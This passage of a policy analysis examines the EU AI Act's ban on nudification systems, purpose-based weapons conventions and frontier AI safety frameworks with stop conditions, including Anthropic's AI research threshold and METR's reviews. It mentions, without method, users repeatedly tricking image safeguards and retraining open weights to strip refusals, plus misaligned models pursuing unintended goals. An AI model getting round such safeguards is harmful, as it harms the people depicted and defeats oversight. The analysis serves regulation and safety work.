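Consent is a more promising defence. A service that makes explicit pictures of adult performers can be lawful if they agree, but under recital 12, it should have reliable ways to collect and demonstrate the consent of the person depicted. A checkbox where the uploader states that a colleague agreed would probably not be enough.

Suppose a company offers a general-purpose image generator on its own website, with filters on prompts and pictures. The generator isn't intended for nudes, but some users will try to make them, so its legality depends on the safeguards. If one user gets a forbidden picture after hundreds of attempts and nobody can repeat the result, that is weak evidence that the safeguards are inadequate. But if a trick works every time and spreads on a forum, the result is reproducible, and the company has to fix the weakness. Recital 12 specifically includes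 foreseeable ways around the safeguards.

The rules are less clear about safeguards that were adequate at release but later become inadequate. The duty to correct misuse suggests a continuing obligation. However, placing on the market is by definition a single event, the first supply of the system, so a company could argue that it complied on that day. According to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026), the Commission opened a consultation on 2 December on draft guidelines for the two new bans, and the consultation closes on 8 January 2027. The final guidelines could settle whether the obligation continues after release. As in 2025, the bans took effect before the guidance was ready.

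The hardest case is an image model whose developer publishes the weights, so that anyone can run a copy at home. Open-source systems are exempt from much of the Act, but not from Article 5. The developer can clean the training data and train the model to refuse, but it can't filter prompts on other people's computers or recall the copies. Recital 12 makes some allowance for this, because corrective measures need only be reasonable given how the provider released the system.

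Suppose a published model refuses to make nudes, and a hobbyist retrains it on a small set of explicit pictures until it complies. If the retraining is a "significant technical modification", the original developer isn't responsible for the result. Otherwise, almost any open-weight image model might be unlawful, because people can retrain all of them. Neither the new paragraphs nor the recital defines the phrase. A hobbyist who publishes the altered version under his own name may become a provider, but only if he supplies it in the course of a commercial activity. Someone who uploads it for fun could escape that part of the ban. The original developer might also argue that the weights alone are a model, not a system, so Article 5 wouldn't apply until somebody built a product around them.

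These gaps would matter more for a dangerous capability than they do for images. A drafter who borrows the wording for models that can help make weapons should say how much retraining counts as significant, perhaps as a cost or a number of hours, and name published weights.

### A ban or a safety duty

The day before the bans took effect, Michael McNamara, who helped lead the European Parliament's work on the amendment, said that the EU was now "stopping it at source" (Kitson, 2026, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*). But the amendment allows companies to sell systems that can produce the forbidden pictures if they take adequate precautions, so it is debatable whether this is a ban.

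There is a good case for calling it a safety duty. Providers of general systems can supply them lawfully if they take enough care, which an outright ban would not allow. An inspector has to judge whether the safeguards were reasonable for the system, and graduated obligations require the same sort of judgement. In recital 14, the European Parliament and Council defend the amendment's effect on free expression and business by describing the bans as "closely tailored", partly because providers of systems with other purposes need only take reasonable and adequate measures.

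Safeguards are no defence, however, for the maker of a purpose-built nudification app or for a deployer who sets out to make such pictures. An authority also doesn't have to show that significant harm occurred or was reasonably likely, which it must do under the ban on manipulation. Even for general systems, failure has more severe consequences than under an ordinary duty, because a product without adequate safeguards cannot lawfully be on the market and its provider faces the Act's highest fines.

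The amendment is better described as two rules: a ban on tools built to make the pictures, and a safety duty for general models that carries the same penalties as a ban. Whether the duty is called a ban matters less than whether its standard of care is high enough. The standard rises as safeguards improve, without a new vote, because adequate measures have to match the state of the art. The measures must also demonstrably work, so the standard can't simply fall to whatever a careless industry does.

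The "sufficiently reduce" standard still allows some failures. That may be defensible for images, even though each one can do terrible harm to its victim, because the alternative is to outlaw nearly every image model. It would be much harder to defend for help with a pathogen, where a single failure might kill thousands. A drafter could keep the structure of paragraph 1a but require near-certain prevention. Few general models could meet that requirement, so the safeguards condition would have much the same effect as an absolute ban.

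### Fines and enforcement

The new bans carry the same maximum fine as the rest of Article 5, €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. The percentage gives the higher figure once turnover exceeds €500 million. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) lists another rule that began to bind existing systems on 2 December, which requires AI-generated output to be marked in machine-readable form. The maximum fine for breaking that rule is €15 million or 3% of turnover, so legislators more than doubled the possible fine for a provider with poor safeguards by placing the nudification rules in Article 5.

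National market surveillance authorities, which police product safety, are the main enforcers, with two large exceptions. The Commission's AI Office has exclusive responsibility for most systems built on a general-purpose model by the same company or group that developed the model. The Commission also supervises AI built into very large online platforms and search engines. So a national authority would normally handle a standalone nudification app, while the Commission would normally handle an assistant from a leading AI developer. If a national authority asks the AI Office to act against such a system, the Office has four months to say whether it will.

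Article 85, reproduced in Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties*, lets anyone with grounds to suspect a breach complain to a market surveillance authority. Complaints should help with deepfakes, because victims often find the pictures, but they would help less with a forbidden capability that nobody outside the developer had seen.

The new bans had applied for only three days by 5 December 2026, so enforcement has barely begun. The Commission has so far pursued nudification under the Digital Services Act. In January 2026 it opened an investigation of the social network X, after the case of X's image-generating assistant, Grok. Techkoll reports that the Commission has also asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta whether nudification apps are available or spreading on their services and what they have done about it. These requests may do more in the short run than a fine,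 because an app that disappears from both major app stores loses most of its customers.

The eight older bans have applied since February 2025, but the European Parliament and Council acknowledge in the amendment that member states were late in setting up the Act's governance. Article 99, in the text published by the data protection consultancy DATUREX, requires each country to report its fines under the Act, and any related court cases, to the Commission every year. Countries don't have to report complaints that an authority dismissed or products that a company quietly withdrew, so even a complete set of reports would only partly show whether the bans work.

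## Defining a ban by purpose: the chemical and biological weapons conventions

Article 5 of the AI Act describes each forbidden practice and leaves everything else lawful, so a company can sometimes escape a ban by redesigning its product. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 instead forbid a whole class of materials and then exempt peaceful purposes.

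An older gas ban shows why a drafter might prefer to define a ban by purpose. In 1899, governments meeting at The Hague renounced projectiles that spread asphyxiating gas. Early in the First World War, Germany released gas from canisters, which are not projectiles. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, count this among the cases where delegates regulated a new weapon without foreseeing how armies would use it.

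### What the conventions forbid

The ban in Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention covers biological agents and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful purposes (quoted in *Biological Weapons*, a page by UNRCPD, a United Nations disarmament centre). Peaceful purposes include preventing disease, such as by making vaccines, and protection, such as by testing masks. The article doesn't list organisms and applies to agents of any origin, so it already covers a pathogen someone designs next year.

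Article II of the Chemical Weapons Convention begins with an equally broad class. In the text published by the OPCW, a toxic chemical is any chemical that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its action on life processes. Under the general purpose criterion, such chemicals and the ingredients for making them are lawful only for four kinds of purpose:

- peaceful work such as industry, farming, research and medicine
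- protection against toxic chemicals and chemical weapons
- military uses that don't depend on toxicity, such as rocket fuel
- law enforcement, including riot control.

*What is a chemical weapon?*, a post on the specialist blog The Trench, points out that prohibition is therefore the default. A government that can't justify its stock of a toxic chemical under one of the permitted purposes has a chemical weapon, even if the chemical is new.

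Intentions are easy to lie about, so the exemption applies only "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* calls this the principle of consistency, which lets an inspector compare the stated purpose with something measurable. The biological convention relies on the same comparison, and its phrase "no justification" is arguably better drafted, because it focuses on the stock instead of the owner's state of mind. But the convention gives no figures, and because bacteria multiply, a few grams of anthrax could supply a vaccine laboratory or start a weapons programme. Quantity is therefore weaker evidence of purpose for microbes than for chemicals.

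A purpose test can also produce odd results. Police may fire tear gas at rioters, but soldiers may not use it against enemy troops. Scharre and Lamberth call this perverse, but the rule is meant to prevent escalation, because troops under a gas attack can't tell whether it is tear gas and may retaliate with a deadlier weapon.

### Chlorine under the purpose test

Suppose a waterworks serving 20,000 people keeps a few tonnes of chlorine. Breathing chlorine can kill, so it is a toxic chemical under the Chemical Weapons Convention. But the stock isn't a weapon, because disinfecting water is a peaceful purpose, chlorine suits that purpose, and a few tonnes is a believable amount for it.

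Suppose the manager orders enough for a city of two million and can't explain why. The stated purpose is the same, but the quantity no longer fits it, so the stock loses its exemption even though nobody has built a bomb. If the manager had a flask of the nerve agent sarin and said it was for treating the water, no amount would be exempt, because sarin is the wrong type of chemical for that purpose.

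If an army unit instead took one ordinary cylinder from the waterworks to drop on a village, the gas in it would become a chemical weapon. The amount is small and the chemical is the same, but its purpose is now to poison people. A device specifically designed to release the gas would also be a chemical weapon, even if it were stored separately.

In Syria, government aircraft dropped cylinders of chlorine on towns. According to The Trench, no negotiator in the late 1980s and early 1990s believed that anyone would choose chlorine as a weapon again. A treaty that only listed forbidden chemicals would probably have left it out, which is perhaps the best argument for defining a ban by purpose.

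### The schedules

The Chemical Weapons Convention lists chemicals in schedules, but OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals* states that these do not define chemical weapons. The schedules determine which factories must report their activities and admit inspectors. Negotiators sorted the chemicals by their danger as weapons and by how much legitimate industry needs them. The thresholds below come from UKNA's *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2016), a guide for manufacturers by the British authority that implements the treaty.

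| Group | Example | Inspectors may visit a declared site if it | Minimum notice | Normal limit on a visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1: little or no peaceful use | Sarin | makes any | 24 hours | None |
| Schedule 2: limited commercial use | Thiodiglycol, used in inks and in making mustard gas | exceeds 10 kg, 1 tonne or 10 tonnes a year, depending on the chemical | 48 hours | 96 hours |
| Schedule 3: large-scale commercial use | Phosgene, used in plastics | makes over 200 tonnes a year | 120 hours | 24 hours |
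| Other organic chemicals | Many industrial products | makes over 200 tonnes a year | 120 hours | 24 hours |

British companies must declare Schedule 2 chemicals at a tenth of the quantities that make a site subject to inspection, according to UKNA (2025). Inspectors check that the declared figures are right, that the site isn't secretly making Schedule 1 chemicals and that nobody is diverting chemicals to weapons. In Britain, they have visited Schedule 1 sites every two or three years on average and Schedule 2 sites every three or four.

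The ban on chemical weapons is absolute, even where these graduated obligations don't apply. A small drum of thiodiglycol may fall below every declaration threshold, but it is still a chemical weapon if its owner means to make mustard gas. A chemical that isn't on the schedules escapes routine inspection, but using it as a weapon is still illegal. When attackers used a Novichok nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury in 2018, no schedule listed that family of chemicals. The convention's members added Novichoks in 2019, but using them as weapons was already illegal.

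Governments can still exploit the difference between the purpose test and the schedules. The Trench observes that Russia tends to emphasise the schedules, including in its arguments about chlorine. Anyone who combines a broad ban with a list should therefore state, as the annex does, that the list doesn't define what is banned.

The ban on chlorine weapons is as absolute as the ban on sarin, but much harder to check, because the world makes and uses more than 55 million tonnes of chlorine a year, far too much for international inspectors to follow. OPCW's *To exclude completely the possibility of the use of chemical weapons* suggests that countries protect such chemicals with their own measures, like reporting requirements and export controls.

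### Two compliance records

On 7 July 2023, the United States destroyed the last munition in its declared chemical stockpile at a plant in Kentucky. OPCW (2023) announced that its inspectors had verified the destruction of every declared stockpile, 72,304 tonnes in all. Nearly all of it had belonged to the United States, which declared almost 30,000 tonnes, and Russia, which declared about 40,000 (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Completes Landmark CWC Destruction*). The convention had 193 members at the time, and only Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan had not joined.

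The inspectors could verify only what governments declared. Syria joined the convention in 2013, after a sarin attack killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus. It handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals for destruction, but OPCW investigators later concluded that its air force had since carried out several chemical attacks, including one with chlorine that killed 43 people in Douma in 2018. The other members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021.

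The OPCW had long reported gaps in Syria's declaration, but it couldn't close them while Bashar al-Assad was in power. After he fell in December 2024, its staff and the interim authorities found a cache of undeclared weapons, which the organisation disclosed on 26 May 2026, according to Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria* (2026). Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026) reports that Syria then destroyed at least 42 aerial bombs, in the first such effort since 2014. Inspections had given inspectors good reason to suspect undeclared weapons for a decade, but the weapons were found only once Syria had a government that wanted to cooperate.

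The convention has a stronger tool that might have helped, the challenge inspection. Any member can demand one at any site in another member country, declared or not, with 12 hours' notice. UKNA says no country has ever requested one. Governments may fear that if an inspection found nothing, it would embarrass the country that requested it and prompt a request in return.

The Biological Weapons Convention has 189 members but no inspectorate. According to UNODA, a member that suspects a breach can consult the others or ask the UN Security Council to investigate, but any permanent member of the council can veto an investigation. Negotiators spent years on an inspection protocol, until the United States rejected the draft in 2001.

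The Soviet Union was one of the three governments that kept the original treaty documents, and it held a veto in the Security Council. It also ran a vast secret biological weapons programme from the 1970s onwards, much of it inside Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, which Soviet officials blamed on contaminated meat. Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president, admitted the truth only in 1992, after defectors had described the programme to Western governments.

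Inspectors may not explain why the two conventions had different results, because the cases also differ in other ways. By the time the chemical convention took effect, the United States and Russia wanted to get rid of most of their chemical weapons. Biological work is also easier to hide, because a weapons laboratory can look much like a vaccine plant, so inspectors might have missed Biopreparat too. Still, a treaty's clean reputation means little without some way of checking compliance, since the biological convention appeared for almost two decades to be working better than it was.

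### Blinding lasers

In 1995, members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty on weapons that cause excessive or indiscriminate harm, adopted a protocol that forbids laser weapons "specifically designed" to blind people permanently. Many armies could build them, but Scharre and Lamberth find that none has put them into service. They class the protocol as a pre-emptive ban because governments agreed to it before the weapon was in use.

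Campaigners for a ban on autonomous weapons cite the protocol as proof that governments can act before a technology spreads. Sceptics answer that armies gave up very little. The protocol still allows "dazzlers", lasers that blind people temporarily and so have much the same effect in battle. Scharre and Lamberth think permanently blinding lasers would have had military value, but they attribute much of the ban's success to its narrow scope.

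The protocol is a fair precedent for a narrow AI ban that leaves users a good substitute. It is a much weaker precedent for banning a broad ability, because AI models can acquire dangerous abilities as they become more generally capable, whereas a range finder doesn't turn into a blinding weapon as engineers improve it.

Like the weapons conventions, the protocol also defines its ban by purpose. It covers what a laser is for, not its power or wavelength. Scharre and Lamberth think this is the right approach for new technologies. Drafters rarely predict technical details correctly, so an early ban is more likely to last if it addresses what a weapon is intended to do.

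### Why some weapons bans held

Scharre and Lamberth built on studies by the legal scholars Sean Watts and Rebecca Crootof to compare attempts at arms control, from ancient rules against poisoned arrows to recent treaties. They counted an attempt as successful if it restrained what governments did, even if there were some violations.

Military value matters most in their account. Nuclear weapons are more horrible than gas, but several countries keep them because no other weapon does the same job. Gas has some value, since it forces enemy soldiers to fight in masks, but most governments have decided that this isn't worth the suffering and the risk of retaliation. By contrast, popes banned the use of crossbows against Christians in 1097 and 1139, but crossbows were in widespread use by the end of the twelfth century.

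Clear limits also help. "No gas" is easy to understand, and soldiers can tell when someone has broken the rule. Governments had much less success with rules that allowed a weapon in some circumstances. Treaties between the world wars required submarines to warn merchant ships before attacking and to provide for the crews' safety. Surfacing to do this made a submarine easy to ram or shoot, so all sides abandoned the rule during the Second World War.

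A treaty can have a simple rule even when its definition is complicated, so this objection to purpose tests, which also allow some things and forbid others, is weaker than it seems. Members of the 2008 treaty on cluster munitions promise never to use them "under any circumstances", while the definition excludes weapons with fewer than ten small bombs if they meet several technical conditions. Similarly, under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a soldier needs to know only that chemical weapons are forbidden. The harder questions about purpose fall to officials and inspectors, who usually have more time.

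The third factor is whether others can check compliance, which doesn't always require inspectors. In the 1920s, for example, rival navies could watch each other's shipyards. A treaty's legal status seems to matter little. Fear of retaliation matters a great deal, and Nazi Germany, which used poison gas extensively, never used it against powers that could retaliate with gas.

These are judgements about historical cases, and the factors are hard to separate. A ban on a useless weapon may survive even if its wording is vague and nobody checks compliance, because nobody has much reason to cheat. The study gives good evidence that bans on valuable weapons are likely to fail, but weaker evidence that clear wording or inspections could prevent this.

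### Testing the transfer to AI

A purpose-based AI ban could forbid anyone to develop, keep or supply a system that can break into secured computers, except for listed purposes such as testing one's own defences. The system's abilities and people's access to it would have to be consistent with those purposes. The limit on access would serve the same function as the Chemical Weapons Convention's limit on quantities. A security firm could give the system to twelve vetted employees, but a company could not rent it to anonymous subscribers.

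The Chemical Weapons Convention relies on inspectors being able to judge purpose from physical evidence. For example, they can compare the tonnes of chlorine at a site with the amount a town needs to treat its water. AI models have no comparable measure, and most developers could truthfully say that their general-purpose models are for peaceful use. Scharre and Lamberth raise a related problem with military AI, where a "smart" missile may look exactly like a "dumb" one.

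A regulator can find some evidence of purpose outside the model, in the advertising, the customers, the safeguards and any extra training. If a company trained a model further on break-in techniques and sold it to anyone who paid, its purpose would be fairly clear. The consistency requirement would also help, because customer service for a shop doesn't require the ability to break into servers.

The shop's supplier might answer that the ability was an unwanted result of general training. In a similar case, the Chemical Weapons Convention does not count a plant as a weapons production facility if it makes a forbidden chemical as an unavoidable by-product, provided that the chemical is no more than 3 percent of the output and the plant is open to inspection. An AI rule could likewise tolerate an unwanted ability if the developer reported it and kept users from using it. But no one has an equivalent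 of the 3 percent limit for AI, so this would work better for specialised systems than for general-purpose models.

A more serious difficulty is that AI models can be copied. The OPCW's members took 26 years to destroy their declared chemical weapons, and inspectors could verify that the material was gone. A developer can delete a model in front of an inspector and keep a copy on another drive. Scharre and Lamberth add that a government could update its software after the inspectors left, far more easily than it could build new missiles. Microbes are a closer comparison than chemicals, since one vial can regrow a stockpile, but the biological convention's record isn't encouraging.

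The usual reply is to control the hardware instead. Training a leading model and running it for many users both take large numbers of advanced chips, which few companies can make. Scharre and Lamberth think chip restrictions could be a basis for arms control, but warn that more efficient methods may reduce the computing power needed. Chip controls could support a ban on training or large-scale use, but they would do little to stop a small group from running a stolen copy for itself.

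A third objection is that the conventions bind governments, while companies build most of the leading AI models. This is the easiest to answer. The Biological Weapons Convention requires each member to prevent violations on its territory, and Britain made the chemical convention binding on companies through the Chemical Weapons Act 1996. OPCW inspectors routinely enter private factories, accompanied by officials who help protect trade secrets.

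The companies' incentives are a bigger problem than their legal status. Chemical manufacturers gave up little by renouncing nerve agents, which had almost no commercial use. AI developers sell coding ability, and hacking ability is hard to separate from it. Retaliation also wouldn't restrain developers as it restrained armies, because if one broke a ban, its rivals might retaliate by breaking it too, which would hurt the public more than the offender. Penalties would have to deter developers instead.

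Finally, AI may be too valuable for governments to give up. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) say that the United States, China and others are investing heavily in AI because it could increase a state's power. Péczeli (2024) thinks arms control can help manage competition in emerging technologies, but not limit their development. These are good reasons to doubt a broad ban. Scharre and Lamberth themselves compare "no AI" to a late-nineteenth-century promise not to industrialise, but they think governments could agree to limit particular military uses.

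By that standard, some dangerous capabilities are much better candidates for a ban than others. Nearly all governments have renounced biological weapons, so they would lose little by forbidding AI systems that help people make them. A system that copies itself without permission is of little use to an army that wants to keep control of its weapons. But intelligence services want hacking ability, and many already have it, so governments would probably ignore a ban on it, as medieval armies ignored the ban on crossbows.

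## Building the alternative: graduated obligations with a stop condition

A government that won't ban a capability can still regulate the companies that build it. The EU, California, New York and Illinois have placed graduated obligations on developers of the most capable models. Many of these obligations began as company policy. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, introduced the first safety framework of this kind in September 2023, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI. Eleven other companies adopted similar frameworks, and legislators in the EU, California and New York then built on them.

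### What the laws require

| Law | Developers covered | Main duties | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for models with systemic risk | Presumed for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations | Test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, protect it from theft, report serious incidents | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | Those with a model above 10^26 operations; the heaviest duties apply above $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report critical safety incidents within 15 days | $1 million per violation |
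| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Large frontier developers, with over $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027 and imposes similar duties. It adds a requirement for annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, which no other state law had, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

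The fines differ more than the duties. A developer with a turnover of €10 billion could owe up to €300 million in Europe, but at most about €1 million per violation in California.

Developers also have a lot of freedom in how they assess risk. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models calls for "state of the art" risk modelling, but Jackson and colleagues point out that the Code doesn't define the term and that experts haven't agreed on what the state of the art is. Two companies could therefore both comply yet reach very different conclusions about similar models.

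### Stop conditions in law

The Code of Practice has the clearest stop condition in these rules. A developer that signs it must define levels of risk in advance, at least partly by what a model can do, and explain which levels it would accept. It then assesses the model against those levels, with a safety margin for uncertainty. It may go on developing, releasing or using the model only if it finds the risks acceptable. If they aren't, or soon won't be, it must take measures such as adding safeguards, restricting access or withdrawing the model, and assess the risks again before proceeding.

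This rule covers development and use, so it applies to internal models that a ban on release would miss. Its weakness is that the developer decides what is acceptable. Signing is also voluntary, although a developer that doesn't sign must show another way that it meets the Act's requirements. The Commission has a stronger power under Article 93 of the Act, which allows it to request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model and to fine a provider that doesn't comply.

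SB 53 does not itself include a stop condition. California can fine a large developer for failing to follow its own published framework, so the state can enforce a stop condition only if the company has written one into that framework. The company can later remove the condition if it publishes the revised framework with a justification. Some company promises also fall outside the framework that the state enforces. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), for example, is voluntary, and the company addresses SB 53 in a separate compliance framework.

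California and New York both came close to stronger rules. SB 1047, which California's legislature passed in 2024, would have forbidden developers to release a covered model if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable critical harm, such as mass casualties. It would also have restricted using such a model for anything beyond training and testing. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. His main objection was that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, while smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous.

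New York's legislature passed a similar ban on deployment as part of the RAISE Act in June 2025. In return for her signature, Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the ban and brought the act close to SB 53. Under either ban, a court, and not only the developer, could have decided that the developer's risks were too high, though it would have had no agreed way of measuring them.

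### Thresholds in company frameworks

A typical company framework links a capability level to a test and a required safeguard. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines a "High" level for several kinds of capability. In cybersecurity, a model reaches High if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks. Staff run automated tests, then more thorough ones where needed. An internal safety group reviews the results and advises the company's leadership, which makes the decision. A model at High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one at the next level, "Critical", also needs them during development.

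The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* works similarly. It adds early warning tests, which should alert the company before a model reaches a critical level. All three companies have a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, but they define it differently and attach different consequences to it.

| Framework | Threshold | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or progress doubles in pace, probably because of automation | Security projects, monitoring, alignment assessments and published reports |
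| OpenAI, April 2025 (Critical) | A superhuman research agent, or a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for months | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | AI progress accelerates substantially over historical rates because of AI, or AI can automate the work of any of its AI research teams | Stronger security, and a documented safety argument before release or large-scale internal use |

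OpenAI's halt is the only outright stop condition among these three consequences, but its threshold is also much higher than a doubling.

Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, use two thresholds in their *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025). Yellow lines are early warning signs, and red lines mark risks they consider intolerable. Below the yellow line, a developer can release a model with routine monitoring. Between the two lines, it needs stronger safeguards and tighter control over deployment. Beyond the red line, it should suspend development or deployment until it has reduced the risk. The yellow line gives a developer time to prepare before it has to stop. Anthropic concedes in its policy that it might be sensible to add thresholds with less demanding safeguards below its AI research line.

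### What Anthropic's threshold measures

The AI research threshold matters because faster research could bring the other dangerous capabilities before anyone has safeguards ready. In November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met its own threshold.

It did so through the part of the threshold on the pace of progress. For this part to be met, Anthropic must "observe or expect" AI capabilities to improve twice as fast as they would without significant help from AI, and twice as fast as the quickest progress it has seen without such help over at least three model generations. It must also be plausible that automation, rather than more staff or computing power, accounts for much of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration if it continues.

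In the policy's worked example, computing power grows threefold in a normal year and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9. Doubling the pace means making two normal years of progress in one, for a gain of 9 × 9 = 81. If computing power still grows only threefold, algorithms have to become 27 times as efficient, which is three normal years of algorithmic improvement in one.

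Doubling the pace therefore takes much more than doubling the researchers' output. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates that algorithms would have to improve about two to three times as fast as before. Better algorithms require both experiments and researchers' labour. If the two matter equally and the computing power for experiments doesn't grow faster, labour has to increase by the square of the speed-up, or roughly four to nine times. New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra puts the necessary increase at perhaps tenfold today. She calls this very uncertain, but Anthropic staff have informally reported a figure of about twelve.

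### How the threshold changed

Until February 2026, Anthropic also had a lower threshold, for a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. If a model had reached it, the company would have had to make a case that it had reduced the risks from misaligned models, which pursue goals their developers didn't intend. On 10 February, Anthropic (2026) announced that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't reached the threshold. It added that confidently ruling out that a model had reached it was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like.

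Two weeks later, the company replaced its whole policy with version 3.0, which dropped the lower threshold and kept the higher one. The company described the higher threshold as the point at which AI could compress two years of progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one.

The new version also dropped the stop condition. In 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* had allowed deployment only if a model was sufficiently far from the next threshold or had passed it with the required safeguards in place. Anthropic had also implied that it would pause development if it couldn't keep risks acceptable. Williams and Freund point out that this promise always had an escape clause, which at first covered only an extreme emergency and later applied whenever a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards.

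Anthropic's main reason was competition. The total risk depends on every developer, so if one paused while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The company also argued that the old policy gave it a reason not to admit that it had reached a threshold, because reaching one could trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause.

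Critics saw the change as a broken promise. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a blog post about it, lists the abandoned commitments, including one not to move ahead if doing so would be dangerous. Williams and Freund were also rather negative at first, and they still think the change makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. But they already doubted that the company would ever pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise it wouldn't keep. They also value the company's new risk reports, which cover some internal models.

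Their sharpest objection is that if competition is the problem, Anthropic should, by its own logic, push harder for regulation that binds everyone. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since proposed principles for AI legislation. Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that keeping control of a model depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back.

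In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that the remaining threshold means doubling the rate of progress. Readers had noticed that the February wording could also mean doubling researchers' productivity. The company said the clarification didn't significantly change the policy's substance. On Cotra's figures, however, researchers would have to become four to nine times as productive to double the rate of progress, so the rejected meaning would have set a much lower bar.

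### Measuring a factor of two

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed Anthropic's reasoning about this threshold several times. In May, METR (2026) found that the company's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion on automated research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how people used its models, which METR considered weak evidence because of its sample size and framing, among other problems.

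In its public risk report of August, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company's central estimate in the private version was just below two, which it thought more likely too high than too low, though it considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated that one of the leading indicators in the private report implied a factor of 1.97.

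In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its models of 15 July were low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it.

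METR published a broader assessment on the same day, 5 November. Lorica (2026) recounts in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR's staff had spent 11 weeks on data about released and unreleased models, computing power and staffing, and had interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Cotra, who works at METR but wasn't involved in the project, concluded the next day, writing in a personal capacity, that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

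The estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and including other companies' models brought the figure down to 1.4. Outsiders can't resolve this uncertainty because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers. That concern is legitimate, but it means the public may see less of the evidence of a breach when that evidence is stronger.

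### The November determination

Anthropic announced its decision in a document for investors. While preparing to sell shares to the public, the company amended its prospectus on 2 November to warn that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Eight days later it filed *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). In the passage Zinner quotes, the company says it has met the threshold because of its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models, not because of what it has observed from current ones.

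The day before, Anthropic had written in the documentation for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that it didn't think the model met the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. Zinner notes that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other about where the company's research is heading.

The word "expect" was useful because benchmark results arrive after the research that produced them, so a company that waits for proof of a doubling will learn of it late. Anthropic admitted in its filings that it had previously identified a significant acceleration only after it had occurred. But outsiders can't check an expectation without seeing the forecasts behind it, and METR lists forecasts for future models among the material it couldn't publish. Anthropic doesn't specify in the filing which future models it has in mind or how much acceleration it expects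 from them.

Reaching the threshold doesn't require Anthropic to stop anything. It plans to complete ambitious security projects, log all critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for threats, assess its models' alignment, and become better at finding ways around its safeguards than the outsiders it pays to do so. It will report on all this, subject to external review. It had launched the security projects by April, before the announcement.

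Anthropic recommends much more for the industry as a whole. At this threshold, it says, a developer should make a strong argument that not even a team backed by a leading state could use or steal its models to cause a catastrophe. The argument should also cover the company's own staff, including the chief executive. Anthropic says it can't commit to these recommendations unilaterally, but has promised to try to follow them when it is confident that other relevant developers are doing the same.

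Even the duty to arrange an outside review is uncertain. The policy requires a full review when a risk report has important redactions and covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic concludes has crossed the threshold. But the company based its determination on future models and hasn't said that any current model has crossed it, so it could argue that the duty doesn't apply yet, despite its general plan for reviews at this stage. Anthropic says it is still evaluating the implications and will publish more.

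### Did the threshold hold?

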